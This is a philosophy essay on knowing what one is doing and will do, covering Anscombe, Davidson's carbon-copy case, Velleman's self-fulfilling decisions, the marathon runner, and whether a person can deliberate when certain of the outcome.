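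Only an efficient cause could make the act happen, and knowledge is hard to treat as that cause because it must be true. The man whose pipe has a hole in it and a man whose pipe is sound both think that they are filling the tank, and both pump equally hard, but only the second knows that he is filling it. The thought that moves their arms is one they share, so it needn't be knowledge. Knowledge can still affect how an action continues. If Vashti knows that she has beaten the egg whites, she will go on to fold them in. But Nora's expectation had the same ordinary kind of influence when it kept her from looking up the bus times. Such influence can fail, and it leaves Vashti free to give up and fetch the cereal.

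### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson produced the best-known objection to the claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing. In his example, a man is trying to make ten legible carbon copies by writing on the top sheet of a thick stack. He presses hard but has no idea whether the writing is reaching the last sheet, so he doesn't believe that it is. If it is, he is making ten copies, and surely intentionally, since that is why he is pressing so hard. But if knowing something involves believing it, he doesn't know that he is making ten copies.

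One reply is that he knows only that he is trying to make ten copies, or that he intends to. He no doubt knows this, but he would know it just as well if he had put the carbon paper in upside down. The reply therefore gives up Anscombe's thesis, which was about what is happening, in this case on the tenth sheet.

Michael Thompson instead appeals to the difference between doing something and having done it. Someone who turns back halfway across a road was crossing it, although she never crossed it. Thompson points out that a man making ten carbon copies would normally check the stack, take out the good sheets and write again until he had ten. Even if he needs five rounds, he is making ten copies, and knows he is, from the first faint impression onwards.

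This is a good answer for anyone who can try again. But suppose the man has a single form to fill in and must hand over the whole stack at once. Then whether he is making ten copies seems to depend on whether the writing is reaching the tenth sheet. Thompson could insist that he is making ten copies even if the last sheet stays blank, but Anscombe doesn't allow the same for the man at the pump. She says that if the water is running out of a hole, he isn't replenishing the supply, and we would be joking if we said he was. Schwenkler adds that the man might look at his gauge to find out whether he is filling the tank now, not just whether he has finished.

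Skill offers another way to defend Anscombe. A clerk who has made carbon copies for years knows how hard to press, and can tell you without lifting a sheet that he is making ten. His skill can explain why this answer is more than a lucky guess, though the skill isn't the same thing as the knowledge. Schwenkler describes knowing how as a capacity, and practical knowledge as knowledge of what is happening when one exercises it. His example of the pumps shows how reliability matters. If there are two identical pumps, only one supplies the house, and the man happens to have noticed only that one, he doesn't know that he is filling the tank. If nine out of ten pumps supply it and he has picked one of the nine, perhaps he does.

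The appeal to skill works for the clerk but not for a beginner. A defender of Anscombe could say that the beginner's success is too lucky to count as intentional, and so he isn't a counterexample. Schwenkler answers that acting intentionally requires less reliability than knowing does, and the beginner's case supports this. He pressed as hard as he could in order to make ten copies, and he got ten because he pressed so hard, so it would be odd to deny that he did what he set out to do.

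So the claim is false if it covers every description under which an action is intentional. The example does not refute a narrower claim about more immediate descriptions, because the man does know that he is writing and pressing hard. Anscombe says that people are rarely wrong about their performance "in its more immediate descriptions", and making ten legible copies is not a very immediate description of what the man is doing with his pen. For less immediate descriptions, Schwenkler requires only that the person think he has some chance of succeeding.

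### Knowing by intending

Davidson's argument assumes that knowledge involves belief. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, denies this, and reads Anscombe as denying it too. On Campbell's view, practical knowledge involves an intention as ordinary knowledge involves a belief. She imagines setting off for a bar, meeting her housemate on the way and absent-mindedly walking home with her. When the friend waiting at the bar rings, she would say "I meant to", rather than "I believed I was going to the bar, and all the evidence pointed to that". She is left with an intention, whereas someone whose ordinary knowledge fails is left with a belief.

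The proposal explains why the shopper changes his basket and not his list, since intentions set a standard for what people do. It also accounts for the man who knows about the poison but is only doing his job. His knowledge that he is pumping comes from intending to pump, while his knowledge that he is poisoning the household comes from belief.

Campbell's account requires giving up the view, held by nearly all epistemologists, that knowing something requires believing it. She instead adopts the philosopher John Hyman's account, on which knowing a fact is being able to use it as a reason. Different things can underlie the same ability, just as a dog and a snake can both swim with very different bodies. A belief may give someone the ability to use a fact as a reason, and she argues that an intention may too.

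What people say when they make mistakes supports her less clearly than the story of the bar suggests. Someone who finds that she has been drinking your coffee is quite likely to say "Sorry, I thought this was mine", which reports a belief. Campbell can allow for this, since she accepts that a mistaken belief may accompany the mistaken performance. But then the belief may have been part of the knowledge all along.

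Dropping the requirement of belief removes a step from Davidson's argument, but on her account the man with the carbon paper still doesn't seem to know that he is making ten copies. He certainly intends to make them. To know that he is making them, he would have to be able to use that fact as a reason, for instance to tell the office that it needn't order any more. But he has only the hope that the copies are coming out.

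If a person can know what she is doing without believing it, it is also harder to connect knowledge of action with decision theory. Her knowledge needn't come with a high credence, so we can infer little from it about the probabilities she should give to her own acts. Those who hold that an intention is a kind of belief avoid this problem, but they also have trouble with the man with the carbon paper. They have to say either that he believes he will make ten copies or that he doesn't intend to, and neither seems true.

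## Knowing what one will do by deciding to do it

Anscombe's main examples are of people in the middle of acting. On Thursday evening Nora isn't yet doing anything about Friday's train, though she may already have decided to take it. Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, distinguish two ways of being certain what someone will do. The flatmate is certain because of the evidence, whereas Nora is certain because she has decided. Nobody else can become certain of what she will do by deciding it.

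According to Ogleznev's summary, the paper's thesis is that certainty of Nora's kind is necessarily connected with deciding, intending and acting intentionally. "Necessarily" seems too strong. The man with the carbon paper isn't certain that he is making ten copies, and Nora may decide to take the train while a strike is still possible. But deciding to do something does usually bring a confident belief that one will do it. If someone said "I've decided to take the train, but I have no idea whether I will", we would ask what might stop her.

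In 1971 the philosopher Paul Grice asked how Nora's belief that she will take the train could be reasonable, given that she has learnt nothing new about Friday and has only decided to take it. If wanting a seat led her to believe that the trains were running, that would be wishful thinking. Grice's problem is to explain why her belief that she will take the train is any more reasonable.

### A belief that makes itself true

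The philosopher David Velleman answers that Nora's belief about what she will do, unlike her belief about the railway, helps to make itself true. As Fernandes (2016) explains in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Velleman begins with the psychological claim that people have a standing desire, which they needn't be aware of, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. This desire gives them a motive to do whatever they expect to do, because if they did something else they would, for a moment, not know what they were doing.

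Suppose Nora's motives for taking the train have a strength of 6, her motives for taking the bus 5, and her desire to do what she expects 2. If she expects to take the train, her motives favor the train by 8 to 5. If she expects to take the bus, they favor the bus by 7 to 6. So whichever she expects, she will be right. If she also knows this about herself, then as soon as she believes she will take the train, she has good evidence that she will, namely that she believes it and that such beliefs come true.

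Velleman holds that her decision *is* the belief that she will take the train. She forms this belief because of what she wants, and she sees it as making itself true. Deciding, on his view, isn't wishful thinking, because a wishful thinker's belief does nothing to bring about what she wishes for. The decision theorist James Joyce later adapted the idea, treating a decision as a belief about that very decision.

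He calls Nora's position "epistemic freedom". She can affirm either of two incompatible things about Friday without any risk of being wrong, rather like the obliging person who makes every forecast of his behaviour come true. She would not have this freedom about how to get to work if her motives for taking the bus had a strength of only 3. Expecting to take the bus would raise them to 5, still less than the train's 6, so her expectation would be false.

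Velleman accepts an awkward consequence of this view. If someone favours one option so strongly that no expectation could tip the balance, she can't decide on it. The person who loves porridge and hates prunes apparently can't decide to have porridge, yet that looks like an ordinary, easy decision.

Velleman also uses epistemic freedom to explain why the future feels open to someone who is deciding. Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between causal and epistemic openness in *Free Will XV*. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't necessitate any particular outcome, and epistemically open if they don't necessitate any particular way of describing the outcome correctly. Velleman thinks people have epistemic openness and mistake it for causal openness.

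Suppose determinism is true and the past determines that Nora will take the train. Then it also determines that she will come to believe she will. Even so, if she had believed she would take the bus, she would have been right. Velleman compares her to a doctor who says where a nurse will take a patient. The doctor may already know where the patient will go, but he would have been right if he had named somewhere else, because the nurse goes wherever he says.

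This shows how the future could feel open in a deterministic world, but Fernandes doubts that it explains why the feeling goes with deciding in particular. Suppose that Nora believes she will take the train only because her flatmate, who is usually right, has told her so. Her desire to do what she expects to do will help make this belief true too, and it would have done the same if the flatmate had said that she would take the bus. So she has epistemic freedom over this belief, but accepting it on her flatmate's authority didn't feel like making a choice.

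Fernandes also describes Raamy, who is so stubborn about doing what he expects to do that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would. He is also so afraid of crocodiles that he can't form this belief, and he knows he can't. The belief would be true if he formed it, but he doesn't feel free to swim. To explain why Nora feels free and Raamy doesn't, Velleman has to add that it seems to Nora that she can form either belief. This looks a lot like the feeling of freedom he set out to explain.

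### Whether the evidence comes too late

Those objections don't refute Velleman's answer to Grice, since a decision might be a belief that makes itself true even if this doesn't explain the feeling of freedom. The problem with his answer is that Nora has no evidence that she will take the train until she believes that she will. Before that, she knows only that she will take the train if she believes she will, and that she will take the bus if she believes she will do that, and neither fact is evidence that she will take the train.

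Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, compares this with a case from the philosopher and psychologist William James. A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap. He has no evidence that he can do it, but he will succeed if he is confident and fall if he doubts himself. If he believes he will succeed, his belief makes itself true, but he still adopts it on faith. Langton objects that, on Velleman's account, people make a similar leap of faith whenever they form an intention.

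Nora is better placed than the climber in one respect, because she knows beforehand that her belief would come true. Fernandes adapts a case from Langton that shares this feature. A boy called Carlo has noticed that he always gets the Christmas present he believes he will get. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it, and we may suppose that he has worked this out. Fernandes thinks that he still isn't justified in coming to believe that he will get a toy bear, since he has no more evidence for a bear than for a train set. Velleman's account permits something even stranger, which is believing *against* one's evidence. On his account, Nora could reasonably come to believe that she would take the bus even if everything she knew showed that she would take the train.

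In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber partly defends Velleman. Reaber considers a case in which you are about to ask Laila out, and you think she can tell what answer you expect and will say yes if and only if you expect her to. Critics would forbid you to start expecting a yes, because you have no evidence for it yet. Reaber asks what the ban is for. Rules about evidence are useful because they help people believe what is true and avoid believing what is false, but here you will be right whichever answer you expect.

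Reaber admits that this isn't decisive, but it does seem to answer the charge of wishful thinking, since the problem with wishful thinking is that it so often leads to false beliefs. But it doesn't show that the belief is the decision. In another of Reaber's cases, the king of Mars has captured you and made you his adviser. Each day you read a prisoner's file, and the king measures your credence that he will execute the prisoner, then sets the chance of execution equal to it. At first you probably couldn't get your credences to match your preferences, but after many days you might come to think of yourself as simply deciding who lives.

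By that stage, though, it seems more natural to say that you believe the prisoner will live because you have decided to spare him. Similarly, if Carlo uses his mother's habit to get a bear, he has in effect ordered one, and that is why he expects it. In both cases the reasons for the outcome explain the choice and the choice explains the belief, but Velleman needs the choice and the belief to be the same thing.

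Langton also objects to the desire on which Velleman's account depends. If Velleman is right, a shopper puts butter in his basket partly in order to know what he is doing. But if someone asked him whether that was his aim, he would say no. Velleman compares the desire to people's unconscious aim of avoiding pain as they move about, but Langton replies that people readily admit to avoiding pain when someone points it out. On Velleman's account, the shopper would be mistaken about his aim, not just unaware of it, and so would everyone else whenever they intended anything.

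People are often wrong about their motives, so this objection isn't decisive. A more serious problem may be that the desire seems weak. Spangenberg and Greenwald found only a small average effect of self-prediction, and expectation probably caused only part of it. A desire that weak could determine what someone does only when their other motives are nearly equal, but people seem to know what they will do even when those motives aren't nearly equal.

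### Inferring the act from the intention

If the belief isn't the decision, perhaps it rests on the decision. The philosopher Sarah Paul, building on Grice's own work, argues that people infer what they will do from what they intend. Piñeros Glasscock (2020), in *Alienation or Regress*, sets out the reasoning, which in Nora's case would go like this:

1. I intend to take the train.
2. If I intend to take the train, in circumstances like these, I will take it.
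3. So I will take the train.

Nora knows the first premise because people have special access to their own intentions. Her evidence for the second is that she is able to take the train, nothing is likely to get in her way, and she has usually done what she intended. On this account, Grice's problem has a simple solution because Nora's intention is new evidence of what she will do, much as her decision was on Ismael's view.

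People don't feel that they are drawing an inference, but Paul replies that they can make inferences quickly and without noticing. Kieran Setiya raises a more serious objection. He holds that acting intentionally requires some belief or confidence that one is doing so. If people had to infer what they were doing, they could always fail to draw the inference, and they would then act intentionally without the belief. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, similarly holds that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it, though he denies that the intention is even partly a belief. But the man with the carbon paper is still a problem for such claims. Paul can say that the man knows what he intends but can't rely on the second premise, which seems to describe his situation correctly.

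Piñeros Glasscock asks what the second premise rests on. If it rests on Nora's record of doing what she intends, she is predicting her journey much as she might predict that a fire will warm a room. But the fire will warm the room unless somebody interferes, and Nora still has to get up and go to catch the train. If she treats the matter as settled by her intention, she is looking at herself as a spectator would. Suppose instead that the premise rests on her knowing that she will carry out her intention. That is already knowledge of what she will do, so on Paul's account she needs a further inference to get it, another to support that one, and so on.

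To show what is wrong with being a spectator, Piñeros Glasscock describes Moria, who writes her intentions in a diary as soon as she forms them and treats the entries as irrevocable commands. If you ask about her afternoon, she looks in the diary, reads that she is going to the gym and infers that she will go. She knows that she will go, but not in the way people normally know what they will do.

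Moria is certainly odd, but this may be because she no longer considers whether to do something once she has written it down, rather than because of the inference. Nora knows that she could still reconsider, but she expects not to, because her reasons for taking the train will probably be the same in the morning. Piñeros Glasscock replies that someone who is able to change her mind can't assume, while she regards the matter as up to her, that her intention settles that she won't. But Nora needs to know only that she *won't* change her mind, and, as with the fatalist's argument, this doesn't imply that she *can't*.

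Paul's account doesn't quite fit how people defend what they say about their plans. If a friend asks Nora "Are you really taking the train?", she will probably say that it's raining and she wants a seat, rather than that she has a good record of doing what she intends. Hieronymi suggests that people have a "default entitlement", a phrase borrowed from Tyler Burge, to rely on their own agency. Until something shows that they are unreliable, they may conclude from their reasons for doing something that they will do it, without needing a good record. This would matter for a child making her first plans, who has no record yet. She does seem able to know that she is going to build a sandcastle after lunch, which slightly favours Hieronymi.

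### The marathon runner

What should someone believe when there is evidence that she may not do what she has decided to do? In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler discuss an example from Marušić's earlier work. A runner wants to enter a marathon that allots places by lottery. He has an 80% chance of getting a place. If he gets one, and nothing outside his control prevents him from running, there is an 80% chance that he will run. A well-informed bookie would offer the same odds on both outcomes.

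Marušić and Schwenkler argue that the runner can't treat the two chances alike. The lottery isn't up to him, so his decision can only be to run if he gets a place. But running is up to him, and it would make no sense to decide to run if he runs. He can decide to run unless he has injured his ankle, because an injured ankle would be a reason not to run. He shouldn't make the same exception for feeling like staying in bed, because merely wanting to stay in bed is no reason to abandon his decision.

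The evidential answer is that he should have a credence of 0.8 that he will run, and should plan accordingly. Marušić and Schwenkler object that this commits him to saying "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which they consider incoherent. It does sound odd, but so does "it will rain tomorrow, though there is a 20% chance that it won't", and forecasting the weather isn't incoherent. The oddness seems to come from combining a flat statement with a probability, whatever the statement is about.

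Marušić and Schwenkler hold that the runner settles whether he will run by deciding. Someone who predicts that a politician will enter a race tries to match facts that don't depend on the prediction. The runner's conclusion helps determine the facts, so he may believe that he will run because running is worthwhile, even without adequate evidence that he will. They deny that this is wishful thinking. In *Intending is Believing*, they explain that the value of the *action* supports the belief, never the value of having the belief. James's climber is different, because confidence appeals to him as a way to save his life.

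The runner should still take into account the evidence that running a marathon is hard when he decides whether to try and how to prepare. He might join a training group, watch *Chariots of Fire* in the week before the race and give up basketball to protect his ankles. But according to Marušić and Schwenkler, he shouldn't use the evidence to predict whether he will run.

They accept that he doesn't *know* he will run, because there is a 20% chance that he will fail. They compare him to someone who does a long calculation by hand and then learns that people like her often make mistakes in such calculations. She no longer knows the answer, even though her working was correct. So on their view, a decision can make it reasonable to believe that one will do something without giving one knowledge of it. They think this is the right result, since people can have excellent reasons to attempt things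 they may well fail to do.

The view is harder to accept when the odds are bad. Suppose only 20% of people with the runner's training finish the race, and he sincerely decides to finish. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler say that someone needs to weaken or give up such a belief only if the evidence suggests that the action is impossible for him. Since some people like him do finish, he may go on believing that he will.

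Suppose that his sister is thinking of buying a £100 ticket to come and watch. Seeing him finish would be worth £300 to her, but the trip would otherwise be worth nothing. If the chance that he will finish is 80%, the ticket has an expected gain of 0.8 × £300 − £100 = £140. If it is 20%, she can expect to lose £40. In that case, the runner gives her bad advice if he simply tells her that he will finish. It seems sensible for him to say instead, "I'm going to finish this race, but don't buy a ticket", where the second half relies on a prediction.

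Marušić and Schwenkler would say that someone who predicts what is up to him is evading responsibility. That would be true of a runner who took the statistics as a reason to give up at the twentieth mile. But this runner is only trying to save his sister's money, not excusing himself. Hieronymi holds that evidence of one's own weakness can both help one plan and support a prediction, and this seems right. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in these debates, has strong reasons to write a review but knows he will keep putting it off. Hieronymi thinks it would be irresponsible of him just to resolve harder, and that he would do better to turn the review down. He is still at fault, because he can't count on himself to do what he now thinks best, but this is ordinary weakness of will, and refusing to predict it would not make him any better off.

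### Who bought a daffodil

Most people think they are more likely than others to do something generous, and most people can't be right about that. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everybody else. About a month before a charity's daffodil sale, the researchers asked some 250 students in a classroom whether they would buy a daffodil and how many of the other students would. More than 80% said they would buy one, but on average the students expected only about half of the others to. A couple of days after the sale, 43% said they had bought one. The students had greatly overestimated their own generosity, though their estimate of the others was nearly right.

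Dunning describes a similar result for a November election. Among the participants, 84% said they would vote and 68% did, while they expected about 67% of their peers to vote. The daffodil figures depend on the students' own reports, but if some students falsely claimed to have bought a daffodil, the true gap was wider.

If the same students answered both times, nearly half or more of those who said they would buy a daffodil didn't. It isn't clear whether the students were predicting or deciding when they answered. If they were predicting, they would have done better to use the estimate they gave for their classmates, as the evidential answer recommends. If they were deciding, a decision made in a classroom a month ahead was poor evidence of what they would do.

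The second possibility bears most directly on Paul's account. Students who intended to buy a daffodil could have inferred that they would, but the premise that they would do what they intended was false for many of them. Paul allows for this, since she claims only that people generally do what they intend in the right circumstances. The experiment suggests, though, that people are poor judges of whether they are in those circumstances. It is weaker evidence against Velleman, whose account is most plausible for what people expect to do as they begin to act. But if a student's expectation isn't likely to come true, she has no epistemic freedom about whether she will buy a daffodil.

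No experiment could refute Marušić and Schwenkler's claim, because it is about what is reasonable to believe. But the daffodil case doesn't fit their account of how to use the evidence. The runner learns from it that the race will be hard and can respond by training. Buying a daffodil isn't hard, and the students who didn't buy one probably forgot, had no money on them, or never passed the stall. A student could guard against forgetting by noting the date, but she is unlikely to bother unless she first accepts that she will probably forget.

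## Whether one can deliberate when certain of the outcome

A student who thinks she will probably forget to buy a daffodil can still decide to buy one. It is less clear that she could if she were certain she wouldn't buy one. According to the weak thesis, someone who is deliberating can't be certain which of her current options she will or won't choose. Other philosophers have made similar claims about knowledge and belief.

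Carl Ginet, David Pears and Stuart Hampshire denied that a person can *know* what she will decide before she decides it. Richard Taylor argued that nobody can deliberate about what she knows she will do, and Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, points out that Taylor's argument would rule out her *believing* it too. The decision theorist Isaac Levi defends the weak thesis, which rules out only *certainty*, though he also accepts the strong thesis, on which someone deliberating should have no credence at all in her choosing any one of her options. Frederic Schick, another decision theorist, and the economist G. L. S. Shackle held something like the weak thesis. Shackle thought of a decision as a new beginning that nobody could foresee.

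The claim about belief is stronger than the claims about knowledge and certainty, because on the usual view knowing something and being certain of it both involve believing it. Those two claims do not imply each other, since people can know things without being certain of them and can be certain of things that are false.

### Ginet's argument

In 1962 Ginet argued roughly as follows:

1. To decide to do something is, in part, to come to know that one will do it.
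2. Nobody can come to know what she already knows.
3. So nobody can decide to do what she already knows she will do.

Ginet went on to conclude that decisions have no causes. He reasoned that if Nora's decision had a cause, she could in principle find out about it beforehand and so know what she was going to decide, which he had argued is impossible. His conclusion doesn't follow, because an event can have causes without everyone being able to predict it from them. Perhaps only the flatmate could predict Nora's decision.

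Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, rejects the claim that deciding brings knowledge of the future. Someone who has decided to do something may falter, change her mind or die before she does it, so all she learns by deciding is what she has decided. This seems too strict, since people usually do know what they will do once they have decided. But Ginet's argument requires *every* decision to bring such knowledge, and the marathon runner's decision doesn't. Ginet could say instead that deciding brings knowledge of what one intends. It would then follow that nobody can decide to do what she already knows she intends to do. That may be true, but Nora could still learn from her flatmate that she will do something before she intends to do it.

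The claim that nobody can come to know what she already knows is harder to fault, but it may not support the conclusion. A child who has read the answer to a sum at the back of the book can still work the sum out, and she then knows the answer in another way. Hampshire and Hart's distinction between certainty based on evidence and certainty based on a decision suggests that someone who is already certain from evidence what she will choose could still become certain of it by deciding.

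Suppose Nora is looking for a flat, and a source she has good reason to trust tells her that she will choose the one by the canal, but not why. She still has to compare the rents, look for damp and time the walk to the station. When she has finished, she has an intention she didn't have before and reasons to support it. Hieronymi observes that once an action is in the past, something like explanation replaces prediction, and something like justification replaces decision. Nora's source has given her neither an explanation of her choice nor a justification for it.

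She might sign the lease on the canal flat now, reasoning that if she is going to choose it, she will presumably have good reasons. But then she will never have compared the flats, and the good reasons she was counting on may not exist.

A defender of Ginet could reply that Nora is only looking for reasons for a choice she has already made. Kapitan says something like this about a hiker who has decided to take the left fork but keeps thinking about the benefits of the right one. The hiker is still reasoning about what to do, but he is no longer deliberating about whether to go left, unless his thoughts make him doubt his choice. This seems right about the hiker because he already intends to go left, whereas Nora has only been given some information.

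Oldenquist describes a related argument that would cover Nora's case. If someone knows what he will try to do tomorrow, either he has already decided to do it or he believes that it isn't up to him, and either way he has nothing left to decide. Nora doesn't seem to fit either description, but perhaps that is because her source is so unusual. Two other examples rely on ordinary self-knowledge. Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, discusses both as part of a dispute about whether a God who always knows the whole future could ever decide anything.

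The first comes from Philip Quinn. Smith knows that if White invites him to a concert tomorrow morning, he will decide to go. He then learns that White will invite him, and infers that he will decide to go. Kapitan replies that Smith probably knows this only because he already intends to go if White asks him. If so, he makes up his mind when he learns about the invitation, and tomorrow he will merely rehearse a decision he has already made.

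Michael Stocker's example is harder to explain in this way. A man hates winter sports, but his fiancée loves skiing, and he knows that his tastes will grow to match hers, so he knows that he will decide to go skiing next winter. Kapitan wonders whether the man knows that he will change, and whether he already intends to go because he is eager to please her. But the man may have good evidence that he will change and no wish to go yet. If so, he can know what he will decide months before he decides it. That would refute Ginet's claim, but not the weak thesis, which applies only while the man is deliberating. He might lose his certainty next winter when he begins to weigh the cost of the trip.

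People can also deliberate about something they already know but have overlooked. At ten in the morning Mr. Hawkins, another of Kapitan's characters, decides to take his son bowling at three, and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. A minute before the reminder, preoccupied with the day's business, he starts wondering whether to play golf or go bowling. He hasn't dropped his plan, since he will accept the reminder as soon as it comes. Kapitan concludes that someone who is deliberating need only *presume* that she has no belief yet about which option she will take. That presumption can be false, as it is for Hawkins.

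### Levi's serious possibilities

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) gives a version of the weak thesis that doesn't depend on any view about what deciding is. Levi says that someone deliberating should regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning one compatible with everything she fully believes. He takes full belief to be absolute certainty.

Levi was replying to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had stated the weak thesis as a ban on giving any of one's options a probability of 0 or 1. Levi objects that having a probability of 0 isn't the same as being impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but the coin could still land heads every time, even though the probability of that is 0. Similarly, an option could have a probability of 0 and still be a serious possibility, so Levi's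 version forbids less than Rabinowicz's.

Levi concedes that someone who is still deliberating can be certain that she will choose one of her options. If Nora is choosing between the train, the bus and her bicycle, she can be certain that she will take exactly one of the three. But she can't be certain that it will be either the train or the bus, because that would rule out the bicycle, which she is still considering.

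Levi requires this because he expects principles of rational choice to divide a person's available options into those she may choose and those she may not. On his view, if Nora is certain she won't cycle, cycling isn't available to her, so there is no point in asking whether it would be rational.

Suppose you can have either $1 or $100, and you are certain that you will choose rationally. You are then certain that you won't take the $1, so on Levi's view taking it isn't an option for you, and you have no choice to make. But taking the $100 is surely a choice, even if a very easy one. Levi has to deny that people can be certain of their own rationality while they are deliberating, which also puts him in conflict with game theorists who assume common knowledge of rationality.

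The mistake seems to be the step from "I certainly won't take it" to "it isn't available to me". As with the fatalist's argument, being sure you won't do something doesn't make you less able to do it. Levi could reply that he is describing how things look to the person deliberating, who can't seriously weigh an option she has already ruled out. Whether we should accept that depends on our judgments about particular cases.

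### One locked door

Peter van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that exactly one of them is locked, but he doesn't know which. Van Inwagen suggests that the man can't deliberate about which door to leave by. This seems right, even though leaving by either door is a serious possibility as far as the man can tell. So uncertainty about what one will do isn't enough to make deliberation possible.

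According to Kapitan, people regard an act as open to them only if they presume that they would do it if and only if they chose to. The man in the room can't presume this about leaving by the left-hand door, which may be the locked one. But he can presume it about *trying* the left-hand door, so he can deliberate about which door to try. Kapitan also imagines a man behind a single door that will either fly open at eleven o'clock or stay locked. He doesn't know which will happen, but he has nothing to deliberate about, because his choice will make no difference. Levi, citing Schick, agrees that options presuppose efficacy.

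Suppose the man with two doors finds out that the left-hand one is locked. He will stop considering it. A defender of the weak thesis could say he stops because he is certain he won't leave by that door, but it is just as likely that he stops because he thinks choosing it would be useless. To separate the two explanations, we need someone who is certain she won't do something but believes she would succeed if she chose to do it.

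Kapitan thinks Nadia is such a person. She is in an ice cream shop, and she dislikes chocolate ice cream, which also gives her a horrible rash. She believes she would eat it if she chose to, but also that her dislike and her fear of the rash will keep her from choosing it. Kapitan says she therefore no longer regards eating it as open to her. He concludes that it isn't enough for her to believe her choice would be effective. She must also presume that nothing she believes settles whether she will eat it.

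But the rash and the taste are already excellent reasons not to consider chocolate, so it isn't clear that her prediction makes any difference. If she learnt that the shop had a delicious new recipe that wouldn't give her a rash, she would probably reconsider, however sure she had been that she wouldn't choose chocolate.

### Refusing a bribe

An honest official makes a better test. A builder offers her £10,000 to approve an unsafe block of flats. She knows that she will refuse, but she thinks that she is able to accept, and she knows that nothing would stop her if she chose to. She differs from another of Kapitan's examples, a compulsive truth-teller who doesn't consider lying to his best friend because he thinks he is unable to choose to.

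Most honest people would probably refuse without deliberating. But suppose her son needs an expensive operation, and she feels she owes it to him to think about the offer. She considers what the money would pay for, and then what could happen to the people who would live in the flats, and she refuses. Even if she was confident all along that she would refuse, it seems wrong to say that she didn't deliberate.

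Someone could object that the official made up her mind long ago and is now only rehearsing her decision. That may be true if she once resolved never to take a bribe. But she may never have thought about bribes before, and may have inferred from how she handled other temptations that she would refuse. She would then have no earlier decision to rehearse. One could insist that her honest character already amounts to an intention to refuse, but then every reliable disposition would count as a decision, and it is hard to see what could be a counterexample.

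Her confidence may even depend on her deliberating. She expects to refuse because she expects to see what is wrong with accepting. If she used her prediction as an excuse not to deliberate, she would have less reason to trust it.

The official therefore seems to be a counterexample to the claims about knowledge and belief, but she isn't one to the claim about certainty, because she may think there is one chance in ten thousand that she will give in. If so, accepting the bribe is still a serious possibility for her.

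### The crystal ball

Suppose instead that a reliable crystal ball shows you the result of your choice. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge about the future that the future events themselves cause, which makes it more like remembering than forecasting. In his example, you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that you will take the $1.

Gallow thinks you should take the $100. The prophecy hasn't changed what you want or what you would get from either choice. If the oracle is right, you will choose badly, but people often know they are going to do that. In Gallow's example, you know you will stay in bed and miss an important meeting. It would be absurd to argue that you no longer have any reason to get up because you are going to miss the meeting anyway. You know you will miss it only because you know you will stay in bed, and if you got up, you wouldn't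 have known either of these things.

Gallow distinguishes between what is known and what is inevitable. If you took the $1 and protested that you had known you would, he would answer that you could have begun to deliberate. You could have seriously considered choosing the $100 and formed an intention to take it. As you saw yourself reaching for it, you should have become increasingly confident that the oracle was wrong or that you had misremembered what she said. Deliberation can destroy foreknowledge in this way, and Gallow advises you not to take it for granted while you deliberate.

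Gallow applies this advice to an example from Reuben Stern. You would enjoy smoking, but it causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks that you may as well smoke, since you know that your lungs will blacken whatever you do. Gallow adds the assumption that you are confident only smoking would blacken them. In that case you don't know that they will blacken *whatever* you do, and if you find yourself not smoking, you should start to doubt the oracle.

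Spencer (2018), in *No Crystal Balls*, argues that such cases can't arise if the future in question is still undetermined. He uses "crystal ball" for anything in the present that carries information about an undetermined part of the future, such as a magical stone or a time traveller's brain, and he holds that crystal balls are metaphysically impossible. Suppose the oracle knows that a fair coin will land tails. Gallow, who disagrees with Spencer, says the chance of tails is still 50%, though you should be more confident of tails than that. According to Gallow, Spencer would say that if the oracle really knows this, the chance of heads is already 0.

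If Spencer is right, nothing could show you a choice that was still undetermined, but this does little to protect the weak thesis. Something could still show you a choice that the present state of your brain had already determined. You could also be certain that a crystal ball was working even if such things are impossible, and the weak thesis concerns only what you are certain of. Spencer also seems to accept that people can know what they will choose. *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* discusses his principle that if you know you will choose an option and know that it is better than all the others, you may choose it. Gallow replies that this principle is incompatible with both standard causal decision theory and Spencer's own theory.

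Gallow's advice about the $1 is closer to Levi's view than it first appears. Gallow lets you *begin* deliberating when you know what you will do, but he then tells you to take the other option seriously, and you are supposed to lose your certainty when you do. If the oracle had said that you would take the $100, you could compare the two sums, take the larger one and believe her throughout.

### What a deliberating agent must believe

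One reply to the weak thesis is that to deliberate, people need only believe that their choices will be effective. This explains why the man with two doors can't deliberate about which one to leave by, and it allows the official to think about the bribe. It also allows you to deliberate about the $100 whatever the oracle says.

In *The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, Kapitan (1994) relies on a principle that conflicts with this reply. He holds that a person intends to do something only if she first feels that it will take a deliberate effort and that it is still contingent whether she will make that effort. The first part seems right, since people don't form intentions about things that will happen without any effort from them. But being certain of the outcome doesn't make the effort unnecessary. Part of what the official is sure of, when she is sure that she will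 refuse, is that she will think about the offer and turn it down.

Another reply is that a person's beliefs need only be consistent while she deliberates. Kapitan defends determinists in a similar way against van Inwagen's charge that anyone who rejects free will contradicts himself whenever he acts deliberately. A determinist believes that whatever he does is already determined, but he needn't believe of any particular option that it is determined. Suppose an astrologer convinces Nadia that the stars have already ruled out one of the 32 flavours left after chocolate, but doesn't tell her which. She can still look along the counter and choose the one she would like best.

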